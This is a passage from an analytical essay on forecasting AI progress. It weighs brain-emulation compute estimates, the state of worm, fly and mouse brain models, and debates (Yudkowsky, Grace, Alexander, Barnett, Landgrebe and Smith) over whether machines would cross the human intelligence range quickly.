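Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. A metabolome model needs ten million times as much computing power as a spiking network. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind brain models use. Counting only arithmetic, a spiking network would need about 15,000 of these chips and a metabolome model about 150 billion.

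A 2026 calculation based on Zanichelli and colleagues' data puts one human emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. It assumes a level of detail between a spiking network and full electrophysiology, in which each neuron has five compartments with separate voltages, and synapses weaken with use and then recover. A model with 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 time steps per simulated second needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly all of them for synapses. The arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 H100s, and moving the data in and out of memory quickly enough would take far more.

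To get the number down, the calculation makes three further assumptions:

- **Fewer updates.** The software updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If neurons fire about once a second on average, almost all of the 10,000 updates per second would otherwise change nothing of interest.
- **Compact storage.** Each synapse takes up about 20 bytes, including the extra values needed for long-term learning. The whole brain then fits into 3.5 petabytes, and since an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, this takes roughly 40,000 chips.
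- **Deleted synapses.** The lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 chips require the software to remove many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that the chosen level of detail is enough, and nobody knows whether it is. If an emulation needed to track proteins, existing computers could not run it even with these savings.

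Speed is also limited, to about five times real time. Each step of the simulation covers a ten-thousandth of a second of brain activity, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. Ten times real time allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the update. Bostrom's ten-thousandfold speed-up would allow only 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres. That speed-up would need very different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

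Renting 20,000 chips at $2 each per hour costs $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times real time, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, forty times as much as an expert who charges $200 an hour. Hanson expected emulations to undercut human wages, but they could do so only after the large early savings that he thought would be easy.

### How far the work has got

The next table shows where the work stood in late 2025, mostly following Zanichelli and colleagues.

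| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | Crawling, and steering towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Imaged in full, with corrections under way | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Responses of neurons involved in feeding and grooming |
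| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Activity in pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | No human behaviour, only test runs with simplified neurons |

Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, far earlier than any other animal's, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm began building a simulation of the whole animal in 2011. OpenWorm's model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or follow chemicals and temperatures as a real worm does. Its designers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let electric charge in and out of a neuron), and they filled some of the gaps with data from other animals.

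BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, goes further by connecting brain, body and surroundings in a loop. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the worm had trouble moving forward, which is good evidence that the modelled wiring helps produce the movement. But they set the strengths of the connections by adjusting them until the model's activity resembled recordings, not by measuring them, and several different sets of strengths might fit those recordings equally well. The model also can't learn.

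Another approach is to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. To extend them to about two minutes, the researchers would need roughly thirty times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, even a perfect version would be a simulation of the worm's neural activity, not an emulation.

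The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its brain has not been harder to model in every respect. Models of the whole fly brain already predict how some circuits respond. Worms may be harder to model this way because most of their neurons don't produce spikes, so the simple spiking models that suit other animals don't suit them.

The main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain is a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of the whole brain would need about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current AI chip is fast enough, and four to seven together have enough memory. But nobody has the connectome of a whole mouse brain, or the measurements needed to model how its neurons behave.

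According to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible, "potentially within the decade", and would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Both forecasts depend a good deal on funding, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and a large investment could speed up the work. Even so, researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of a worm's 300 neurons for forty years and still have not simulated everything the worm does.

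### A cat-sized simulation that was not a cat

In November 2009, a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, and some reports said it had a cat's brainpower. Henry Markram, who ran a Swiss project to simulate rodent brain tissue in fine detail, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM. He objected that the simulated neurons were points, without the branches or detailed ion channels of real ones.

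The simulation matched a cat's cortex in numbers of cells and connections, but there was no evidence that it could do anything a cat does. Ari Schulman wrote on the website of The New Atlantis that he knew of no attempt to test it against a cat's behaviour. He also listed what its makers had assumed: that the neuron is the basic unit of the mind, that nothing smaller matters, that a neuron's electrical firing is all that counts, and that the mind's program lies in the connections. He pointed out that they could easily have simplified the neurons further and used the freed computing power to simulate more of them, producing an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" simulation that was no more like an ape or a human.

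In 2024 a group simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips at roughly 1/120 of real-time speed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations of this size as feasibility tests. The number of neurons does not determine a simulation's level of ability. This one did not reach human level, and simulated worms were still learning to steer at the time.

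The second premise has a similar problem with fidelity. Adding detail to a model of a human brain does not take it from mouse to cat to person, because the model has human wiring from the start. The added detail affects how well that wiring works. Fidelity is not even a single quantity. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models separately on seven things:

- accuracy of the wiring
- share of the brain's neurons
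- variety of cell types
- ability of the connections to change
- detail within each neuron
- chemical signals that adjust whole circuits
- precision of timing

A low score on any of these is a defect, and there's no reason to expect a human brain with several defects to work like a healthy cat's.

The effects of drugs and injuries suggest what an imperfect emulation might do. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue can sometimes still think and speak. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, leave the brain's wiring intact but interfere with forming new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore resemble a person permanently on benzodiazepines. With no rules for learning, it might talk sensibly for a few minutes and remember none of it. It would be better than a chimpanzee at conversation but worse than a mouse at learning a maze, so it would have no clear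 place on Yudkowsky's line. With larger errors, it might produce no coherent behaviour.

A defender of the premise could measure progress by complete emulations of one animal after another instead of by fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which researchers first produce well-tested emulations of worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which details matter before spending heavily on mammals. This version of the premise is much more plausible, since a working mouse emulation would be a good reason to expect a human one eventually.

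But the pace of that climb would depend on brain size, scanning costs and funding, and none of these tracks intelligence closely. An elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a person. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Progress could stall for decades between mouse and human for lack of microscopes, or skip most of the animals in between because nobody paid to scan them.

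### Learning algorithms from part of a brain

Partial success could still matter if it helped engineers work out how brains learn. The cortex looks fairly similar throughout, and some researchers suspect that it uses much the same learning procedure everywhere. If they are right, a team could infer the procedure from a small patch of cortex and write it as an ordinary program, without emulating anyone. One candidate patch is the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in the table, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

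Some opponents of emulation research argue that any project on course to produce a human emulation would first learn enough to build dangerous AI of another kind. Not all of them object to mapping brains. One reply to this concern is that a whole-brain map would add little to what small studies of the cortex have already found, and would mostly help explain the older regions that control drives such as hunger and fear.

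The main doubt about this scenario is whether detailed data would reveal the procedure. In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, Schulman (2009) imagines a friend handing you a long list of instructions, each about as simple as checking whether two numbers are equal. You could carry out every step correctly without realising that you were sorting books by title. Similarly, researchers could copy a patch of cortex accurately and still not know what it computes.

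The history of AI gives mixed support to the idea that studying the brain helps researchers build AI. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified picture of real neurons, and convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, borrowed from studies of the visual system. But backpropagation (the standard way of training neural networks) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) came mostly from mathematics and engineering. The brain may still provide another useful idea, though recent progress has not depended on one.

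An algorithm of this kind would not support the second premise either, because a program built on it, like any other designed machine, would not have to pass through animal levels of intelligence.

### Are the brain's levels separable?

Emulation can only work if some level of detail is enough, and Schulman questions whether the brain has such a level. A computer does, because engineers designed it in layers. Transistors make up logic gates, gates carry out basic instructions, and instructions make up programs. Each layer behaves predictably regardless of the layers above and below it, which is why the same program can run on very different chips. Nobody designed the brain, and its levels may affect one another so much that they can't be separated. For example, changes in brain chemistry alter a person's thoughts, which can themselves alter the brain.

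Schulman describes the history of AI as a retreat to lower and lower levels. Researchers in the 1950s tried to program reasoning directly. Their successors turned to general methods of learning, and advocates of emulation now propose to copy neurons. If neurons are also the wrong level, researchers will have to go lower still, perhaps to molecules. He also asks how accurate a copy would have to be. A processor that got 99.9 percent of its operations right would make a million errors in every billion steps, and most programs would crash almost at once. If brains are as sensitive to errors as processors are, small errors in each modelled neuron could make the copy behave very differently from the original.

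In a comment on Schulman's post about the cat simulation, a physicist argued that real neurons are so noisy that a simulation can't need to be exactly right. Schulman replied that this might be true, but that no one knows which details are noise.

Evidence from worms suggests both that an imperfect brain simulation could work and that it could fail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both worms behave normally. That suggests brains tolerate a lot of variation in their wiring. But Randi and colleagues' experiment shows that a model with perfect wiring could go wrong if it left out the chemicals that act outside synapses. A living brain can also adjust to its own peculiarities as it grows, which a model with fixed errors can't do.

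The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives another answer: having to simulate the brain at a lower level would only delay emulation by a decade or two. But the delay depends on how much lower the level is. By the roadmap's figures, going from electrophysiology to single molecules multiplies the computing power needed by 10^21, or about 70 doublings. That would take 70 years even if computing power doubled every year.

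Like Chalmers, Schulman thinks a low-level emulation of a brain might succeed without much understanding of the mind. He concludes that its makers could then neither control nor improve it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which come down to four:

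1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. No one can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, a system whose behaviour depends on its whole history and does not settle into stable averages, so data about its past are a poor guide to its future. They compare building a human-level machine to building a perpetual motion machine.

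Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, rejects the first step. He distinguishes between producing the same results as a person and producing them in the same way. Two programs, for example, can sort the same list by different methods. He argues that most AI researchers want the results and don't mind whether the machine works like a brain. If he is right, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion doesn't follow, even if a brain can't be emulated.

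Rapaport also argues that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown emulation to be impossible. They present the third step as a mathematical impossibility, like the halting problem, but they offer no proof like Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that existing kinds of mathematics can't model complex systems fully, then cite physicists who doubted that anyone would invent a better kind. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that a book by Thurner and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority on complex systems, says that such systems are not beyond understanding.

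Landgrebe and Smith's best argument is that even a good approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results drift exponentially away from reality. They probably mean that tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the prediction is worthless, as they do in weather forecasting. Rapaport takes the argument as a claim about how long the computation would take, which seems to miss the point.

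That would be a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but an emulation does not have to do that. Weather models stop matching the actual weather after a couple of weeks, but they go on producing realistic weather, with storms and fronts in plausible places. An emulation could likewise drift away from what the original person would have done and still think and talk like a capable human. The drift would matter only if it took the emulation outside the range of healthy human behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith do not show that it would.

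Rapaport makes a related point, which he credits to his colleague Stuart Shapiro. People differ in their abilities, so a machine can reach human level by falling anywhere within the human range, without matching any particular person. The wider that range is, the more inaccurate a brain model can be and still fall within it. If the range is narrow, an AI could cross it quickly, but a rough simulation would also be less likely to fall within it.

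## Whether similar brains mean a short engineering step

The third premise of the brain-simulation argument, that human brains are nearly alike, supports the idea that AI would cross the human range quickly only if moving from one brain design to a similar one takes little engineering effort. If it does, engineers who can build the village idiot's brain must be close to building Einstein's.

### The case for a short step

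Shared anatomy alone gives the premise little support. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a stronger argument, based on how sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Complex biological machinery needs many genes working together. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, selection hardly favours B until most of the population has A. If some piece of brain machinery needs six genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, the chance that a given person has all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Almost nobody benefits, so selection barely favours the genes. Complex machinery therefore has to build up gene by gene, each becoming nearly universal before the next can spread. This is why members of a species share complex parts, such as a bird's wings, but vary in smaller details, such as how smooth the feathers are.

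On this reasoning, Einstein can't have had mental machinery that other people lacked. He may have had a dozen genetic variants that happened to work well together, and he would have passed on about half of them to each child. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, trace both the shared design and the individual differences to evolution, so one can accept that people's brains are built alike without denying that people differ.

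Yudkowsky's readers found exceptions. One pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20 percent of the population carries A, provided B does no harm on its own. The same reader noted that selection can preserve several variants indefinitely if each has an advantage while rare, as with some genes for resisting disease. Another mentioned that perhaps 2 percent of people are "face blind" and that their condition long went unnoticed because they find ways around it. These examples weaken Yudkowsky's word "necessarily", but none of them shows a person with extra machinery, and face-blind people are missing something.

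The timing of human evolution also suggests that the step is short. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), reporting a *Nature* study of ape genomes, our ancestors split from the gorilla's between 10.6 and 10.9 million years ago and from the orangutan's between 18.2 and 19.6 million years ago. The split from chimpanzees came later still, so everything that distinguishes people from chimpanzees arose in a small fraction of the history of mammals. Natural selection has no foresight, and Yudkowsky calls it extremely inefficient, yet it produced these differences with a brain only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and needed no further redesign to get from an average person to Einstein.

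One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that an AI between the village idiot and Einstein was not very likely to exist, and that if it did, it probably wouldn't stay at that level long.

### Rocket cars and dead brains

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at AI Impacts, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this implies much for engineers. She asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some can do a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely crawl. You are building a car that can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. Since the cars in the yard are so alike, you might think that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be going very fast.

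The first home-made car to pass two miles an hour won't soon match the fast rocket cars in the yard, even if some of the rocket cars are just as slow. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work that goes into a fast one, and somebody who knows how it works can mend it in an afternoon. The home-made car contains almost none of that work, and Grace puts the remaining distance at about two centuries. In the same way, the cleverest people may simply be better copies of the design that everyone shares. A severely impaired person would then have a damaged copy of a very good design, while a robot with the same impairments would be poorly designed.

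Her other example is a corpse, whose brain can closely resemble a living person's. If similar brains meant a short engineering step, the step from the level of a dead human to that of a living one should have been short. She notes that machines surpassed dead humans long ago, and that this gave no reason to expect them to surpass living humans soon.

A defender could reply that death isn't a low level of intelligence and that the premise covers only working brains. Yudkowsky had already made a similar exemption. He said Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a village idiot, assuming the idiot had no "knockouts" (mutations that disable a whole piece of machinery). But this exemption is hard to limit, because everyone's brain probably has small defects.

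The reason is mutational load, the stock of slightly harmful mutations that each individual carries. Parents pass on new ones in every generation, and selection removes them slowly. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this produces variation. Say that each child has *U* new harmful mutations on average and that each mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of descendants by a fraction *s*. If people carry *m* of them on average, selection removes about *m* × *s* per person in each generation. The stock stops growing when removals match arrivals:

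*m* × *s* = *U*, so *m* = *U*/*s*.

If each child has one new harmful mutation and each mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, the average person carries 100. If the mutations fall at random, the standard deviation is the square root of that average, or 10, so about 95 percent of people carry between 80 and 120. People all have the same design but differ in how many mutations they carry and where.

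The formula contains no term for how hard the brain was to design. A brain that took evolution ten million years to develop would show the same spread of faults as one that took a billion, if *U* and *s* were the same. Abilities would range from slow to brilliant in either case, so that range tells us little about how hard intelligence is to engineer.

Grace allows that the harm done by a typical mutation would be informative if it were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human. That might be the case if intelligence were made up of many small, separate contributions, with the difficulty of finding each one roughly matching the harm of losing it. A car's fuel tank doesn't fit this pattern, because it is easy to puncture however long the car took to invent.

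She also says that the inference keeps some force, limited by the prior probability, *p*, that mutations alone would produce wide variation. The probability of variation like ours is then at least *p* even if intelligence is hard to design, and at most 1 if it is easy. So observing such variation can multiply the odds in favour of "easy" by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is a half, even odds become two to one at best. Human variation could be strong evidence only if *p* were very low, and Grace sees no reason to think it is.

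Her argument removes a reason to expect designed machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that machines will cross it slowly. The reason still applies to brain emulations, because somebody building one is in the same position as the mechanic with the broken fuel tank. An emulation with a faulty learning rule would contain nearly all of the human design, and correcting the rule might take it from severe impairment to ordinary competence in an afternoon.

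### What the line in the diagram measures

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon suggested that a scale of the effort needed to design each mind might look very different from a scale of what each mind can accomplish. She thought the distance from chimpanzee to human was obviously immensely larger than the distance between two humans on the scale of design effort. She found this less obvious on the scale of accomplishment, especially if one subtracts scores instead of taking ratios.

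Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two graphs would diverge as much as his critics thought. He argued that accomplishments are a poor measure of what he was trying to discuss, "the generator that spins to produce accomplishments". Anyone can put Einstein as far to the right as they like by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He also imagined two clones of Einstein with the same education up to the age of 23. One goes to a lunatic asylum, while the other does physics and writes letters. The second would go down in history as far more intelligent, even if both had many of the same ideas. He then imagined a virus that kills so many people with high IQs that the distribution shifts down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who would have managed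 a McDonald's in our world. In theirs, teachers would have treated them as bright from an early age.

These examples show that a record of achievement depends a good deal on opportunity. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about people who confuse a scientist's status with his potential for research. But the clones have equal ability because he stipulates it, so they don't show how far apart Einstein's generator and the village idiot's are. And an AI company asking when its machines will do physics wants to predict the research they will actually produce.

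A small underlying difference can also make an enormous difference to the output. In a proof of 100 steps where one mistake ruins everything, someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 37 percent of attempts, while someone who gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 38,000. A machine improving steadily from 90 to 99 percent would look useless for most of that time, then become useful rather suddenly. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that performance exaggerates underlying differences, but it doesn't support his forecast, because the arithmetic doesn't determine how many years the improvement will take.

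AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a longer version of Grace's argument, collects evidence that human performance varies widely. A 1957 study of laboratories by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The fastest runners take about half as long as mediocre runners to cover 100 metres, and about a quarter as long to run a mile. The laboratory and contest results leave out people who weren't good enough to take part, so they understate the full range. But they may also overstate differences in general ability, since AI Impacts concedes that learning and other skills might account for much of the variation.

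Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, argues that the debate confuses competence with the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, while blindfolded, could beat him at chess, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played at all. The fair comparison would be with people who have practised as much as Carlsen, and the gap between them would be much smaller. A mouse could not learn chess however much it practised. Barnett also notes that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, needed a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000 in his life. By that measure, a machine could match a champion's competence while learning about 2,000 times less efficiently from each game.

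Barnett borrows Grace's explanation for the remaining differences in learning. If you break one random part in each of a hundred identical widget-making machines, some will stop, some will slow down, some will fail now and then, and others will carry on because the part didn't matter. He thinks that people with no broken parts would learn at extremely similar rates, but that no such people exist.

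Learning speed seems to vary within one person too. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) describes its writer's own case. He picks up musical instruments, typing and video games quickly but can't get a picture from his mind onto paper, and he finds that skill incredibly hard to improve with practice. He thinks slow learning is the fundamental deficit and causes the poor drawings. If he is right, the variation remains even with Barnett's distinction, and some of it is in the ability to learn particular things.

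### Alexander's four explanations

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range with the fact that game-playing programs took decades to go from mediocre human play to the best. He considered four explanations.

The first explanation, mutational load, was Grace's. Alexander usually likes explanations of this kind, but he thought this one didn't solve the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. His objection conflates Salamon's two scales, design and performance. The difference is greater in design, as Grace agrees, but saying that it is also greater in performance assumes the answer to the question he was asking.

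Next he considered purpose-built hardware. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It does only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Human brains may be like this. Catching a ball takes very complicated calculations, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Perhaps bad chess players run chess on a slow, improvised calculator, and masters have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. The worst human players would then be nearly as bad as possible, and a program would need decades to get from their level to that of the best.

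Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses abilities that evolution did build for, such as recognising objects and moving around them. If improvised hardware were the whole explanation, machines should have crossed the human range in driving quickly. But in 2017 it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander's third explanation, based on driving, was that human-level machines have a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. He was puzzled that the average of such a mixture should fall inside the narrow human range so often. A commenter on the essay gave a good answer, which was that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. Nobody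 has held one in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing, because everyone knows the computer would win the first and the human the second.

That left the possibility that the human range is vast. Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, mutations can cause huge differences in intelligence between people and still leave the least able far above any ape. The human range, from 50 to 200, covers three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein.

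The primatologist Marc Hauser went further, guessing that the gap between human and animal cognition, "even a chimpanzee", would turn out to be greater than the gap between a chimpanzee and a beetle. Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* quotes this as an example of how people lump all other species together. It is hard to think of a measurement that would settle whether he was right.

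### What brain measurements can show

Alexander tried replacing his invented scores with two real quantities. The first, the encephalization quotient (EQ), compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The second is brain volume. In a sample of 46 European-American men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he gives a range of 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The table shows each gap as a difference and as a ratio.

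| Gap | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee (EQ 0.5 to 2.5) | 2 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee to human (EQ 2.5 to 7.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Chimpanzee to smallest-brained man (volume) | 550–775 cm³ | 2.1–3.8 |
| Smallest-brained to largest-brained man (volume) | 450 cm³ | 1.4 |

People are further from chimpanzees in EQ than chimpanzees are from mice if the gap is measured by difference, but closer if it is measured by ratio. Alexander didn't know which measure to use, and the data give no reason to prefer either. For brain volume, he concluded that the spread among the men was "about the same" as the gap between the smallest-brained man and a chimpanzee. By his own figures, the spread is between 58 and 82 percent of that gap when measured by difference, and much smaller than the gap when measured by ratio.

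Brain size is a poor guide to which person is cleverer. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so size accounts for roughly 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in scores, and some of this may come from childhood nutrition or parasites affecting both. At that correlation, someone whose brain is three standard deviations larger than average would be expected to score about 14 IQ points above average. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human ability, did not seem to need a brain even twice the usual size. A commenter on Overcoming Bias relayed Richard Dawkins's report that the novelist Anatole France had a brain of under 1,000 cubic centimetres, which would be smaller than any in Alexander's sample.

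Alexander saw this weakness and thought it supported a vast range. He argued that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without shrinking it, so volume probably understates how much people differ. That is plausible, but if volume misses most of what matters, the true range could be almost any width, and the measurement can no longer support the conclusion.

Comparisons across species have the same problem. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* says African grey parrots have the abilities of a human child, with much smaller brains than one might expect. A commenter on Alexander's essay gives dolphins an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 4, well above his figure for chimpanzees. Counting neurons avoids some of the problems with volume but not all, since elephants have more neurons than people do.

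Brain size is a better predictor of ability within the primates. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) uses braincase volume as a correlate of general ability in living species to estimate scores for extinct ones, including several early humans. But a relationship that holds between species may not hold between members of one species, so this doesn't justify Alexander's comparison of the 46 men.

Cantlon (2024) concludes from comparative studies that humans differ from other primates in general ways, not through a single special adaptation or a patchwork of separate ones. This fits the view that the human brain is much like an ape's with more capacity. Yudkowsky argues instead that better algorithms account for most of the difference. If making an australopithecine's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, he says, evolution would have done it much faster, because strong selection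 can change organ sizes quickly. A general difference could come from better general-purpose algorithms as well as from more capacity, so Cantlon's finding is compatible with both views. It is evidence against explaining the difference by a long list of specialised inventions, which engineers would have had to reproduce one at a time.

Genetics provides limited evidence about how much redesign separates one brain from another. Serious Science explains that research into the heritability of intelligence measures differences between people and not the traits they all share, so it can't explain why people talk and gorillas don't. A complete list of the genetic variants that affect IQ scores would describe faults and fine adjustments in human brains without explaining how those brains work. It could still test Grace's account by showing whether low scores come mainly from recent harmful mutations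 or from common variants that selection tolerates. The *Nature* study found human and chimpanzee genomes less similar than the figures people used to quote, but the percentage of matching DNA is a poor measure of how much their brains differ, because most DNA letters reveal nothing about how brains work.

### A wide range and a fast climb

Alexander drew two conclusions from the idea of a vast human range. The comforting one is that if AI progresses at a steady pace, it will take a long time to cross that range in areas like common sense or scientific planning, as it did in chess. The alarming one is that if evolution produced minds so far above the apes in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basics are in place. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen. His biological example was whales,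 which evolved from horse-sized animals within a couple of million years once they had a body plan that could grow and an environment that favored larger size.

His Zoological IQ scale shows how far apart these conclusions are. A machine that takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points gains four points a year, and at that pace it would take 37.5 years to go from the village idiot's 50 to Einstein's 200. But by the periods in Alexander's FAQ, evolution gained 10 points in the fifty million years or so before chimpanzees and 80 in the five million years after, which is an eightyfold speedup. A machine that sped up by the same factor on passing the chimpanzee would gain 320 points a year and cross the whole human range in under six months.

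The scores are invented, so neither figure is a forecast, but they show that a wide range of ability could still be crossed quickly. Expecting a slow crossing because the range is wide assumes a constant speed, and the evidence for a vast range, if it is right, is also evidence that the speed isn't constant.

Yudkowsky offers some support for the alarming conclusion, based on how much energy brains use. A human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent. If more thinking had brought little further benefit, brains would have shrunk to save energy. They grew about fourfold instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He also points out that the whole change, including the better algorithms, did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the view that each small gain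 in intelligence must need vastly more hardware.

However, the pace of evolution depends on how much a trait helps animals survive and reproduce, as well as on how hard the trait is to evolve. Econlib (2005) summarises an argument by the economist Arthur Robson that big brains and long lives had to evolve together. Hunter-gatherer parents devote a lot of resources to slow-growing children, and at chimpanzee death rates they could never have recovered those resources. Apes may have stayed at their level for millions of years because greater intelligence used more resources than it returned in an animal likely to die young, rather than because the next improvement was hard to find. Engineers don't face that tradeoff, so they can't infer how hard each stage is from how long it took to evolve.

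Evolution may also have improved the individual brain less than human achievements suggest. People reached the Moon with the help of a large population and of language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate over centuries. Yudkowsky concedes that the more of this success comes from shared knowledge, the less comes from individual brains, and that learning to accumulate knowledge might be a one-time gain for a species. He doubts that this is a full explanation. Chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, and the printing press brought large further gains long after people had learned to write.

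Mutational load, which badly weakened the fourth premise, gives some support to the fifth. If harmful mutations slightly impair everyone's brain, then a brain of the same design without them should be better than any that has existed. In the model above, where the average person carries 100 harmful mutations and the standard deviation is 10, someone with none would be 10 standard deviations above average, provided that the effects simply add up. Alexander cites a more extreme calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu, that genetic engineering taken to its limit could produce people 100 standard deviations above average. Alexander translates this as an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600. The effects probably stop adding up long before that, just as a car with no faults still has a top speed. Even so, the most able person alive is unlikely to be at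 the limit of what the human design can do, let alone what other designs can.

That conclusion concerns how much room there is above Einstein, not how soon a machine will get there. AI Impacts describes findings that would make human variation more informative about timing. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would probably not be very hard to discover. If people became substantially cleverer just by spending more energy on thinking, adding computing power to a machine might work well too. Either finding would make a fast crossing more likely, but estimating the number of years would still require knowing how quickly engineers make progress, which we can't learn from studying brains.

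## How long machines took to cross the human range in games and image tasks

We can check the fourth premise, that progress will cross the human range quickly, against tasks at which machines have already overtaken people. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, did this with chess. Programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon took about two decades. Grace reasoned that if specialised programs usually cross the range slowly, a general AI should also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. She doubted that combining many gradually improving skills would make the total improve much faster.

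She and her colleagues at AI Impacts later dated the crossing for individual tasks. For each one they had to decide where the human range begins and ends, and the evidence was often poor.

### Dating the crossings

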